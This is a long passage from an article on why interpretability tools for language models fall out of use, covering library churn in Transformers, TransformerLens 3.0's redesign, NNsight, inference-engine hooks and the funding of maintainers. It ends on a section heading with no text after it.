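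These newer models are mostly no longer used to explain neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and OpenAI's own paper contained a sign of this problem. In one layer of GPT-2, neurons averaged 0.147 on a more lenient test, while directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that the researchers had optimized to be explainable averaged 0.718. *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* reports a similar impression from a search for the colour red, in which a learned direction matched well and the results for neurons were "frankly, terrible". Neuronpedia started as a place where volunteers explained neurons, but *Announcing Neuronpedia* reports that it switched to sparse autoencoders, whose features are also directions.

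In July 2024 EleutherAI released a library designed for those features from the start, with scoring as its main change. In OpenAI's method, a model predicts an activation for every word, which takes about 24,000 words and word fragments of prompt to assess five examples. In EleutherAI's tests, a model judges only whether a passage contains the feature, or whether the right words in it are highlighted, which takes about 780. The researchers estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. The new scores correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.61), so the two methods can differ on which explanations are good. Even so, a researcher starting in late 2024 had little reason to repair OpenAI's repository.

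### Fourteen tools and their status

The table below covers a selection of tools and favours well-known ones that left some public trace, so the proportion that survived can't be generalised to all interpretability tools. A dash marks a date, reason or successor missing from the evidence.

Several rows rest on thin evidence. SourcePulse is the only source for the inactivity of three tools. The verdict on graphpatch, a library for changing activations, comes from one curator's remark in a list that ecosyste.ms reproduces as *awesome-interpretability*. Much of the evidence for the surviving tools comes from Neuronpedia's own announcements, collected in *The Residual Stream*. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) supplies the information on Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts that most activate each neuron in a range of language models.

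| Tool | First release | Latest activity found | Status and date checked | Reason for decline | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | Early 2018 | Push, February 2023 | Archived; ecosyste.ms, January 2025 | Needed TensorFlow 1, which Colab dropped | Lucent; TensorFlow 2 fork |
| Lucent | May 2020 | Release, May 2021; push, March 2025 | Not archived; ecosyste.ms, spring 2025 | Newer PyTorch and kornia | Several forks |
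| Microscope | April 2020 | – | Not established | – | Independent collections for single models |
| Ecco | By 2021 | About 11 months before the check | Inactive; SourcePulse, 2025 or early 2026 | – | – |
| Neuroscope | 2022 | – | Lacks newer models; Gerstner and Schütze, February 2026 | New kinds of neuron | GLUScope, for one newer model |
| TransformerLens | 2022 | Redesigned way of loading models, undated | In use; Gerstner and Schütze, February 2026 | Survivor | – |
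| automated-interpretability | May 2023 | About a year before the check | Inactive; SourcePulse, 2025 or early 2026 | Team left; cheaper method for better units | Neuronpedia's fork; EleutherAI's library |
| Neuronpedia | 2023 | Announcement, October 2026 | Active; Neuronpedia, October 2026 | Survivor | – |
| Transformer Debugger | 2024 | About a year before the check | Inactive; SourcePulse, 2025 or early 2026 | – | – |
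| graphpatch | – | – | "Promising but abandoned"; ecosyste.ms, undated | – | – |
| NNsight | By July 2024 | Work with Neuronpedia, January 2026 | In use; Neuronpedia, January 2026 | Survivor | – |
| SAELens | 2024 | New benchmark, April 2026 | Active; Neuronpedia, April 2026 | Survivor | – |
| circuit-tracer | By June 2025 | Support for another type of model component, April 2026 | Active; Neuronpedia, April 2026 | Survivor | – |
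| interp-engine | August 2026 | First release, August 2026 | New; Neuronpedia, August 2026 | Survivor | – |

Age explains part of the contrast. Of the six surviving tools, only TransformerLens and Neuronpedia clearly date from before 2024, and interp-engine is a few months old. If interpretability tools last about as long as robustness tools, whose median lifespan is roughly three years, most of the younger tools would still be active whatever their long-term prospects. TransformerLens and Neuronpedia are stronger evidence that a tool can last, since both have passed that median.

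### Frameworks, teams, methods and services

Lucid's failure is the easiest to diagnose, since the framework it needed became hard to install. Some newer tools have similar constraints. The instructions in EleutherAI's *sae-auto-interp* specify version 0.3 of NNsight. Johnny Lin keeps a copy of OpenAI's sparse autoencoder code on GitHub (hijohnnylin) "specifically to remove version requirements". His fix was to loosen the list of dependencies, a much smaller job than moving a library from TensorFlow to PyTorch.

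The loss of a team is harder to establish from outside. In course notes from December 2024, Atkinson and Feucht credited the neuron explanations in passing to OpenAI's "(departed but not forgotten)" interpretability team, without saying who had left or when. OpenAI did not give up interpretability. Daniel Mossing, one of the researchers behind the neuron explanations, was lead author on Transformer Debugger, a 2024 set of tools for investigating small language models. According to SourcePulse, that repository is no longer active either. In April 2026 Neuronpedia launched a viewer for another OpenAI interpretability project. So a tool can lose its developers even when some of them stay at the same company, because they move on to new projects.

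A method can also become outdated when models change. Neuroscope records the texts on which a neuron is most active. This suits older language models, where one number determines whether a neuron fires. Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers. Either number can be positive or negative, and Gerstner and Schütze found that a neuron can behave quite differently in each of the four combinations of signs.

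Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to show all four sign combinations of the two numbers that determine a neuron's activation. Their example is a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo whose output makes the word "again" more likely. In about 68% of cases the first number was positive and the second negative, and the strongest of these activations usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The connection with "again" appeared only when both numbers were negative, about 17% of the time. The strongest activations in that group often fell on words like "once", where "again" could plausibly follow. These activations were too small to appear in a list of the neuron's highest values, so a tool built like Neuroscope would have missed them even if it had supported OLMo. Gerstner and Schütze also had to use their own fork of TransformerLens to support OLMo.

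Google's withdrawal of TensorFlow 1 from Colab was a different kind of loss, because the code stayed public and unchanged while the free computer that ran it went away. Neuronpedia's operators reduced the same risk for their users on 31 March 2025, when they published the site's code along with four terabytes of data. If they ever close the site, somebody else with enough storage and money could run a copy.

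## Why do new models and library updates break these tools?

Lucid stopped working in Colab because Google withdrew an entire framework, but interpretability tools more often break because of much smaller changes, such as a layer returning its result in a slightly different form. These tools read and edit a model's internal computations, and the developers who write the model's code are mostly free to rename, merge or remove its parts. An ordinary application only sends text into the model and reads text out, so it keeps working after almost any internal change.

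### Internal parts that nobody promises to keep

Most researchers get a model's code from the Transformers library. Hugging Face's *Philosophy* commits the library to not breaking its "public surfaces" and to keeping old model files usable. It also tells contributors to keep behaviour peculiar to a model in that model's own file, where a reader can follow it from top to bottom. This is convenient for someone studying one model, but it means the same part can have different names in different models. For example, GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.model.layers`.

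The form of a layer's output can change too. The silent bugs that Dumas reported began with version 4.54 of Transformers. Before that version, a Llama layer returned a tuple, a short list whose first item held the activations. Since then, it has returned the activations directly, which could cause such bugs. Suppose a researcher writes `output[0][:, -1]` to get all the activations at the last word of every text. This works with the tuple. Without it, `output[0]` contains only the first text's activations, and `[:, -1]` selects the last number at every word of that text. The line is still valid Python, so it runs without an error.

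Sometimes a change like this stops the program. In January, sbhavani (2026) repaired an NVIDIA example that failed with Transformers 4.57 and later. NVIDIA's replacement for a Llama layer still returned a tuple, but the surrounding code now needed only the activations. This is better for research than a failure that goes unnoticed.

### Rebuilding every model in one form

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens avoided these differences by running their own general-purpose transformer instead of Hugging Face's model code. To load a model, the library renamed and reshaped the published weights to fit this transformer, so every model had the same hooks. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` always gave the input to the first layer. "Resid" is short for the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each word that every layer reads from and adds to.

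Somebody had to work out how each new architecture differed from the common form and write code to handle the differences. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls this the biggest difficulty of the first two versions. The library supported about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out, and the backlog of requests for others kept growing.

The rebuilt model also had to produce the same outputs as the original, which was hard to ensure. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer named this as one of two main problems with adding models. The other was that many people didn't know how to add them. Meyer wanted contributors to submit a comparison of the original and rebuilt models' outputs with each addition, and planned a small tool to produce it. Automatic tests were difficult for families such as Llama, whose smallest model had seven billion parameters. One idea was to test the code on a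 tiny untrained version, which would check consistency but not accuracy.

Some mismatches did get through. In the release notes for TransformerLens 2.2.0, the developers wrote that it "greatly improves model accuracy across the board" and urged everyone to update. Accuracy probably means closeness to the original models, in which case researchers using earlier versions had studied slightly different computations. In a comment under *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a user described loading a version of GPT-2 retrained to work without one of its usual steps. TransformerLens overwrote a constant in that step, so the user had to set it again in their own code.

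A uniform design did not guarantee stable names either. Meyer found that some names had changed during version 1, and warned that a project written for 1.0 might need editing to run on 1.17. The maintainers committed to making such changes only in major versions from 2.0 onwards.

### Wrapping the original code

NNsight takes the opposite approach and leaves the model in its original code. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) demonstrate it on Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "The truth is the". They set three neurons in layer 16 to 10 at the last word, which makes the model invert its meaning and produce, for instance, "lie" instead of "truth". This takes three lines of code in NNsight and six with ordinary PyTorch hooks, where the researcher writes a function, attaches it to the layer, runs the model and removes the function.

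Those three lines look like normal PyTorch, but NNsight does not execute them immediately. It first records each operation in what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph, along with where the experiment takes a value from the model and where it puts one back. NNsight then runs the model and carries out the recorded operations at those points. The only restriction is that the combined graph of the model and the experiment can't contain a loop. For example, an experiment cannot use the output of layer 10 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 10 depends on layer 5.

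Because the graph is separate from the model, a researcher can save it as a file or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric to run on a model already loaded there. NNsight now works differently. According to the guide to current versions, it runs the researcher's code in a separate thread, which waits each time it requests a value until the model has computed it.

Wrapping removes most of the work of adding a model and avoids the errors that come from rebuilding one. But researchers have to handle the different names that models use for their parts. An experiment written for GPT-2 fails on Llama at the first reference to `transformer.h`, because Llama doesn't use that name. Changes in the Transformers library also affect the experiment directly.

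Dumas wrote nnterp to add uniform names on top of NNsight. It has renaming rules for each architecture. For GPT-2, `h` becomes `layers`, `attn` becomes `self_attn` and `ln_f` becomes `ln_final`, while Llama needs only one change. Its `layers_output` always gives the activations, even when the layer returns a tuple. nnterp's loading tests caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day.

Dumas lists 26 model classes that passed nnterp's tests, where a class is the code for one type of model. For four of them (DBRX, GPT-OSS, StableLM and one version of Qwen), nnterp cannot yet supply attention probabilities, which measure how much each word draws on each earlier word. The number of architecture families these classes cover is unclear because the paper gives 16 in one place and 21 in another.

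Attention probabilities are hard to support because many models never return them. nnterp reads them from a named variable in the middle of Hugging Face's calculation, so renaming that variable can break nnterp. The researcher also has to use a slower version of the attention code that computes the probabilities explicitly. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* warns that a model might still alter the probabilities after nnterp reads them. nnterp also warns users when nobody has run its tests on their combination of NNsight and Transformers versions, so they know that an update may have broken something.

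### What changed in TransformerLens 3.0

On 17 April 2026, TransformerLens switched to wrapping models with its new TransformerBridge, which runs Hugging Face's own code. An adapter for each architecture matches TransformerLens' names for the model's parts to Hugging Face's names. An example in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* pairs `embed` with `transformer.wte`, `blocks` with `transformer.h` and `unembed` with `lm_head`. The bridge then attaches the same hooks to each kind of part. Meyer had listed a general wrapper among several ideas for version 2, but thought it very likely that none of them would be the solution.

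TransformerLens 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. It supports more than before because each architecture takes less work to add, since an adapter describes a model that somebody else has already written. New tests compare each adapter's output with that of the Hugging Face model. Larson also plans to use AI to write adapters.

Adapters still need repairs when the code they rely on has faults. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, the adapter for the Apertus model works around a loading error in Transformers. The maintainers can delete this workaround once Hugging Face fixes the error. The adapter also makes the model use the slower attention code, as nnterp does.

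Researchers who already used TransformerLens had to deal with several changes, which the migration guide from TransformerLens sets out:

| | Versions 1 and 2 | The bridge in 3.0 | What happens to old code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a model | `HookedTransformer` | `TransformerBridge` | Still runs throughout version 3 |
| Hook for a layer's input | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.0.hook_in` | Old name still works |
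| Model name | `gpt2` | `openai-community/gpt2` | Short name works, with a warning |
| Options for splitting a model across processors, loading only its first layers or setting its maximum text length | Available | Removed | Needs rewriting to use the bridge |
| Simplification of the model's weights | On by default | Off by default | Runs, but some numbers change after a switch to the bridge |

The compatibility is temporary. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the next major version will remove `HookedTransformer`. Larson adds that the old hook names may go at the same time, because keeping them "has a real maintenance cost". At launch, there was no tested replacement for TransformerLens' option to spread a large model over several graphics processors, but Larson expected to provide one within about three months.

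A missing option produces an error message, but the change to the weights is harder to notice because code that depended on the old default can run on the bridge without an error and give different results.

### Same prediction, different explanation

TransformerLens used to rewrite a model's weights on loading so that they were easier to interpret. The rewritten model made the same predictions.

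One of these steps concerns layer normalisation. Before a GPT-2 layer uses the numbers in the residual stream, the model subtracts their mean and scales them to a standard size. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Call the standardised numbers $\hat{x}$, the learned weights $w$ and the constants $b$. The next step multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds another set of constants, $c$. The derivation in TransformerLens' *Further Comments* combines the two steps:

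$$(\hat{x}\odot w+b)\,W+c=\hat{x}\,W_{\text{eff}}+c_{\text{eff}}$$

$$W_{\text{eff}}=\operatorname{diag}(w)\,W,\qquad c_{\text{eff}}=c+bW$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying item by item, and $\operatorname{diag}(w)\,W$ means multiplying each row of $W$ by the matching number in $w$. This is called folding the layer normalisation into the next layer. Folding changes the weights a researcher sees but not the result. If $w$ is 2 and $W$ is 3, the researcher sees 6 with folding and 3 without it.

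A further step subtracts the mean from everything that a layer writes into the residual stream. This doesn't change GPT-2's predictions, because every later layer subtracts the mean anyway. But it does change the activations at a hook, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the simplified model would receive somewhat different inputs if it were run on the unsimplified one. The step would also change the predictions of models such as Llama, which use a variant of layer normalisation that never subtracts the mean.

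The last step affects direct logit attribution, a common way of explaining predictions. A model gives every token (a word or word fragment) a score, or logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Each score is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so a researcher can ask which component did most to favour a particular token.

The conversion from scores to probabilities depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. TransformerLens relied on this property to centre the output weights, so that each component's contributions average zero across the whole vocabulary.

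In a model whose vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, one component might add 3 to A's score and 1 to B's. Centring subtracts the average, 2, which leaves contributions of 1 and −1. If a second component adds 2 to A's score and −2 to B's, centring leaves its contributions unchanged because their average is already zero.

| | A, not centred | B, not centred | A, centred | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
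| First component | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second component | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Total score | 5 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Probability | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The model predicts A with the same confidence whether or not centring is used. Without centring, the first component seems to contribute most to A and to support B slightly. With centring, the second component contributes most to A, and the first counts against B. A researcher looking for the part of the model responsible for A would pick a different component in each case.

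Both sets of numbers are correct. The TransformerLens documentation recommends centring because a component that raises every score equally has no effect on the prediction, but uncentred numbers can make that component look important. A researcher can also avoid the problem by measuring how much more each component adds to A's score than to B's. That difference is 2 for the first component and 4 for the second, with or without centring.

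One extra line, `enable_compatibility_mode()`, restores the old behaviour, and the migration guide describes the new default as the biggest change in behaviour, so users who read it will probably be fine. But anyone who only replaces the loading command, perhaps after seeing a deprecation warning, gets uncentred scores with no error message.

### Frequent releases of the Transformers library

Wrapping makes TransformerLens more dependent on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is changing quickly. *Transformers v5* (2025) reports that the library grew from 40 architectures to more than 400 in five years, with one to three new models added each week. Version 5 also ended support for TensorFlow, so tools that load Hugging Face's TensorFlow models must stay on an older version or move to PyTorch.

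The final release of version 5 followed in January 2026, with 1,200 code changes since the previous minor release, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes*. It removed two features that were useful for interpretability. Head masking let a researcher switch off chosen attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between words. Head pruning deleted chosen heads. Hugging Face dropped both because only a few old models supported them, and suggested that people who needed them stay on version 4. A researcher can still switch off a head with a hook, but a script that used the built-in option needs rewriting for version 5.

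Another change could alter results without causing an error. Version 4 loaded models in 32-bit precision by default, whereas version 5 uses the precision in which the developers saved the model, often 16-bit. An old script would then compute those models' activations with more rounding. This probably matters little for a large effect but could change the order of two nearly equal components.

Developers of interpretability tools have to adapt to these changes. The maintainers of TransformerLens replaced a setting that version 5 had removed, and changed one automatic check to accept a range of values instead of an exact number.

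They also have less time between updates. Hugging Face announced that it would publish minor versions every week instead of every five weeks, so that people could use new models sooner. By 29 October, Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) had reached version 5.22, which works out at about one minor version every 12 or 13 days. Minor versions can also include incompatible changes. Version 5.21 changed how the library splits some models across processors, and people who had written their own plans for splitting them had to update those plans. Three days later, Hugging Face issued a correction with the note "We broke remote code loading in vllm, this fixes it sorry everyone!"

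A researcher can avoid these problems by pinning, which means recording the exact version of every dependency and never updating. This works well for repeating an old experiment, but it doesn't help much with new models, because support for them comes in the same releases as the incompatible changes. Transformers, for example, added support for Mistral Large 4 in version 5.22, so anyone studying that model through the library needs that version or later.

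### Engines built for speed

The Transformers library is often too slow for large models, so companies and many researchers run them on inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which process as much text as possible on the available hardware. Interpretability research sometimes needs that speed. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. At 100 tokens a second, this would have taken about a year.

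The methods that make inference engines fast also make activations hard to read. Engines join words from unrelated texts into one long list, so a tool has to work out which text each activation came from. They process long texts in separate pieces. They also split the model across several processors, so each may hold only part of a result. And they often record a sequence of operations once and then replay it without calling ordinary hooks, which are Python functions.

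Goodfire's engineers modified a copy of SGLang. They read activations only after the processors had combined their results, and they left out the recorded sequences, which mainly speed up the writing of new text. Their version processed 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight graphics processors, so ten such machines could finish the job in six hours. But the owner of a modified copy has to carry the changes over to each new version of the engine or do without the new version.

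Even a familiar activation can be stored differently in an inference engine. *VERS* (2026), which describes a steering method, reports that vLLM keeps the residual stream in two parts, so the method's hook has to edit their sum. A hook moved over from Transformers that read only one part would return numbers that looked plausible but were incomplete.

Without additions, vLLM doesn't expose most of the places where TransformerLens has hooks. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *vLLM Hook v1* that it offers no way to read or change important internal states, including activations. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, makes an exception for the residual stream.

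Several groups have written additions to fill the gap. Ko and colleagues' plug-in can place its own steps inside the recorded sequences, so it slows the engine only a little. But it depends closely on vLLM's internal design. Its original version replaced one of vLLM's components with a modified one, while version 1 attaches differently and needs a particular new part of vLLM to run.

*vLLM-Lens*, an April 2026 post about a tool in a UK government code repository, gives an idea of how much speed researchers gain. The tool's developers generated 1,000 responses with a 30-billion-parameter model and saved the activations from one layer. The tool was 8 times faster than plain Transformers, 11 times faster than NNsight's version for vLLM and 45 times faster than TransformerLens. The exact ratios don't mean much, because the developers had tuned the tool on the same computers they used for the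 test, and a forthcoming version of NNsight matched it on a single processor. But a roughly tenfold difference between vLLM and Transformers can decide whether an experiment is practical.

The faster tools have usually been more limited. vLLM-Lens reads and edits only the residual stream. When vLLM-Lens's developers tried NNsight's version for vLLM, it worked with only one vLLM release. The interp-engine library offers more, with 34 standard hook points. Lin compared its results for more than 50 models with those of other tools, found several wrong outputs in the other tools, and helped correct them.

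Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* that existing tools support models spread over several processors less well than models on a single processor, even though the most capable models usually need several. Difficulties like these may have kept researchers on weaker models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that, of those published since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although much better open models were available. They suspect that engineering obstacles are part of the reason, but cost and habit could produce the same pattern.

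### Models without the expected parts

Some tools break because a new model lacks the component they read, and better engineering can't fix that. In a transformer, attention compares each word with the earlier ones, and many interpretability methods start from the resulting probabilities. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far and update it at every word, so they have no attention probabilities to read. TransformerLens 3.0 can load two Mamba architectures and several hybrids, but Larson describes this support as rough and in need of more work. A wrapper can attach hooks to the summary fairly easily, but researchers then need methods to interpret it, and those written for attention mostly won't carry over.

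Newer transformers also depart from the common form. Mixture-of-experts models divide a layer's neurons into groups and use only a few groups for each word. In Flint, a model that Hugging Face added in October 2026, most layers select 6 of 256 groups for each word, plus one that is always in use. A tool that records a given neuron will therefore find no value for it at most words. Some recent models have several residual streams, so "the residual stream at layer 5" no longer identifies a single stream. Lin added separate hook points for these streams.

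Interpretability tools cannot work on models that companies offer only through their own interfaces. Users send and receive text, but don't get the activations or gradients (measures of how small changes inside the model would affect its output) that researchers need. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built their remote service partly to show that an interface could safely give many people this access at once. The service runs open models, though, because its operators need a copy of the weights. TransformerLens and the additions to vLLM also require the weights.

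## Who maintains the tools, who pays, and what keeps some alive?

The Transformers library changes about every two weeks. Keeping an interpretability tool compatible with it takes steady work, and few research jobs pay for that. Researchers earn credit mainly for papers and often change jobs, while funders tend to look for new projects. TransformerLens and Neuronpedia have lasted because particular people kept working on them, at times with only a few months of funding left.

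### Credit for papers, little for upkeep

*On credit attribution and research software* (2026) describes the career problem in lattice QCD, a branch of physics that simulates quarks on a grid. A developer's software might gather hundreds of citations, and the developer might be an author of the first paper that uses it. But if colleagues then treat the software as a working tool, the developer isn't an author of the later studies, and coding leaves less time for work that does earn authorship. The paper questions why an early-career researcher would do more than the bare minimum under these conditions, and whether a line in the acknowledgements counts for anything in hiring, promotion or funding.

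Maintaining software earns less academic credit than writing new software. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) argues that maintaining a tool may eventually bring more citations, but earns far less credit for the same effort than a new paper. Universities' record systems add to the problem because they log new outputs, while maintainers mostly improve existing ones. These arguments come from people close to research software, so they are better evidence of how developers see their incentives than of how much credit maintainers lose.

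Many of the people who write interpretability tools also have very short-term positions. The Long-Term Future Fund was a charitable fund that paid many independent AI safety researchers. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, lists its grants from May 2023 to the following spring. No stipend with a stated length runs for more than a year, and many run for three to six months. Matthias Dellago, for example, received six months' support for a master's thesis on attention and planned to develop a tool for other researchers afterwards. Sviatoslav Chalnev received six months' support in July 2023 for interpretability research and open-source tooling. The description of Chalnev's second grant, in April 2024, mentions only research. Grantees usually wrote these descriptions themselves and kept them short, so Chalnev may well have continued working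 on the tools, but the second grant didn't commit anyone to doing so.

People with the right skills also get better job offers. Linchuan Zhang, that list's main author, believes that Anthropic hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders. Anyone who takes such a job has less time for the code they published before. Company teams also break up, as seems to have happened at OpenAI after it released its code for explaining neurons.

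### Grants for starting things

Funders find the value of maintenance hard to judge. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026), by the organisers of a workshop for academics and industry professionals, lists an open question about how to fund maintenance "whose impact is often diffused and therefore difficult to measure". A new feature can have a deadline and a demonstration, but users often notice nothing when maintenance goes well.

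The Long-Term Future Fund granted $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains about 15 websites and other projects for AI safety. Zhang and colleagues report that one fund manager strongly supported the grant, but two others who looked closely thought it fell short of the fund's standard. Oliver Habryka, another manager, was enthusiastic about the group's record but not particularly keen on any single project. He thought good infrastructure work often consists of scattered help that is hard to document. The grant passed after a vote, but an applicant without an enthusiastic supporter among the managers would probably have failed.

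Government funders have a similar difficulty. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has grants for sustaining research software, but investigators at one of its meetings wanted to change the perception that such a grant means the end of funding. The meeting's report, *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC* (2025), also recommends that software count as much as papers in grant reports, and that further funding depend partly on measures of adoption. Those measures would help a library with many users but might do little for a small tool that a few groups rely on heavily.

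The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other funders had entered the field and that the fund's managers had more valuable uses for their time. The fund's lead, Caleb Parikh, also found some of the most exciting grants legally awkward for its parent charity. These included grants to individuals, the kind a tool maintainer without an institution would receive.

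The successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, which would cover a maintainer for a year. But it supports early-stage work by individuals, new organisations, and existing organisations with new projects. Maintaining an old library fits that description poorly, although an individual could still apply. Maintainers therefore have good reason to present upkeep as something new. EA Funds expects far more money for AI safety in the coming years and argues that too few organisations will be able to spend it. A library with one maintainer and no legal entity would be badly placed to benefit.

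### Three people and one library

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, created TransformerLens in 2022 and later stopped working on it. By early 2024, many pull requests (proposed code changes) had been waiting a long time for a reply. At the end of March, Joseph Bloom, the developer of SAELens, asked Bryce Meyer to take over as primary maintainer. Meyer had worked as a software engineer for almost 15 years and in AI safety for about nine months.

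Meyer began part-time in April. Within the first month, he and other contributors dealt with every open pull request and merged about 30, from around 20 people. TransformerLens evidently had enough volunteers to write code but had lacked someone with the time and authority to review it. Meyer also had to tidy the existing code. One file had grown to almost 3,000 lines, with 18 classes in no particular order, and quite a few parts of the library had no tests.

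The Long-Term Future Fund had already given Meyer $50,000 in August 2023 to build and enhance open-source interpretability tools, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some accounts of his funding add a $90,000 stipend from the same fund. Zhang and colleagues' list of grants ends in April 2024 and doesn't include the stipend, so it was either awarded later or reported by mistake.

When Meyer took over TransformerLens, he hoped to work on it full time for at least a year. In 2025 he was asking for donations on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money. He needed $13,000 for the next two months, of which $10,000 was for him and $3,000 was for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. If he raised the full $30,000, he could manage the library for the rest of the year. He was mainly asking donors to fund the redesign that became version 3, which he aimed to bring to a beta release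 in those two months, and ordinary upkeep would get whatever was left over.

Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply and had paid for the two months. He disclosed that he had an obvious interest as the library's creator. Callum McDougall, who had relied on TransformerLens to create the ARENA training course, called running such a library "a neglected and difficult task". Meyer later reported that the beta was out and that full-time development was funded until the end of the year.

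In February 2026, Jonah Larson became primary maintainer because Meyer needed to step back. In the announcement, Larson doesn't say why Meyer needed to or who, if anyone, funds Larson's own work. The change came soon after Meyer's last known funding period ended, but the timing alone can't show that money was the cause.

The second handover went more smoothly than the first. Meyer had worked on other projects with Larson, a software engineer with ten years' experience, and introduced Larson to TransformerLens. Larson followed the redesign from the summer of 2025, began contributing that autumn, and so had known the code for some months before taking charge. Meyer stayed available for advice, and version 3.0 came out about two months after the handover.

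Both successors were professional engineers. An engineer may be easier to recruit for this job than a researcher, since an engineer's career depends less on publishing. But both were found through personal contacts, and it was lucky that Bloom knew Meyer and Meyer knew Larson. If either pair had not known each other, the library might have gone without a maintainer for much longer.

### Would a paid maintainer save money?

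In a comment supporting the 2025 appeal, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote that over 500 public GitHub repositories relied on the TransformerLens package. They included code from Meta's researchers and from the AI safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. The figure comes from a supporter and has no breakdown, but it allows a rough comparison between paying one maintainer and leaving users to make their own repairs.

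Suppose a maintainer costs $90,000 a year. That is more than the $60,000 a year implied by Meyer's 2025 appeal ($10,000 for two months), but less than most experienced engineers could earn elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund commonly offered about 70% of what it expected a grantee to earn in industry, according to a rule quoted in a reader's comment on its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. By that rule, $90,000 would suit someone who could earn about $129,000.

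Now suppose that without a maintainer, each of the 500 projects would spend ten hours a year on repairs, that an hour of a researcher's time is worth $50, and that a maintainer would make all these repairs unnecessary:

$$500 \text{ projects} \times 10 \text{ hours} \times \$50 \text{ per hour} = \$250{,}000$$

The maintainer would cost $90,000 and save users $250,000, a net gain of $160,000. Without the maintainer, users would spend 5,000 more hours, about two and a half years of full-time work.

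If only one assumption changes, the two sides balance at 180 projects, at 3.6 hours of repairs per project, or at $18 an hour. An hourly rate that low is unlikely for people who can do this work, but the other two assumptions are much less certain.

| Assumptions | Saving to users | After paying the maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 projects, 10 hours each, all repairs avoided | $250,000 | $160,000 gain |
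| Only 150 projects still in use | $75,000 | $15,000 loss |
| Only 3 hours of repairs each | $75,000 | $15,000 loss |
| Maintainer avoids half the repairs | $125,000 | $35,000 gain |
| 250 projects in use, half the repairs avoided | $62,500 | $27,500 loss |
| 1,000 projects, counting private code | $500,000 | $410,000 gain |

The number of active projects is the assumption most likely to reverse the result. A repository still counts as depending on TransformerLens after its authors have published their paper and stopped working on the code, and most code written for papers stops changing within weeks or months. It is plausible that fewer than 180 of the 500 need any repairs in a given year. Projects with pinned dependencies may need none.

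The ten-hour figure could also be too high, because users can copy a fix that another user has published. Coding agents speed up repairs too, although they also help the maintainer. A maintainer also creates some work for users. If moving to version 3.0 took each project two hours, the saving in the first row would fall from $250,000 to $200,000.

However, 500 is probably too low a count of the people who benefit, because it leaves out private code, courses such as ARENA, and researchers who use the library without publishing. The calculation also omits new research that wouldn't happen without support for recent models, and mistakes that nobody notices. With these included, a maintainer for TransformerLens looks like good value, though by a smaller margin than in the first row. For a library with 20 dependent projects, the same calculation would give a saving of $10,000, and a full-time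 maintainer would not be worth the salary.

Even under the favourable assumptions, users are unlikely to pay for maintenance. Each project saves $500, and its share of the maintainer's cost is $180. But a project that contributes nothing gets the same repairs, and collecting $180 from each of 500 research groups would take a lot of work. That leaves a donor or an institution that cares about the field as a whole to pay.

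### A federal grant

The National Deep Inference Fabric has had much more money than TransformerLens. NSF announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build it, and HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* lists the award as running from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. That averages $2.25 million a year, enough to pay 25 maintainers $90,000 each, although the project also has to set up a computing service and train people across the country.

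NSF commits the money in stages. It started with $1.6 million and had reached $6.2 million by August 2025, with about $2.8 million still to be committed. According to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, the computing power comes through DeltaAI, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, and a network of 63 universities and colleges helps extend NDIF to other fields.

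This arrangement has produced the NNsight library and a working remote service. Four years of support also lets the developers plan further ahead than a two-month donation does. Being based at a university doesn't protect a project by itself, since Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that scientific projects with university authors had slightly shorter lifetimes. The advantage here is the size and length of the award, which ends in April 2028. If nobody renews the funding, researchers could lose the shared computers that let them study very large models.

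### One founder and a fiscal sponsor

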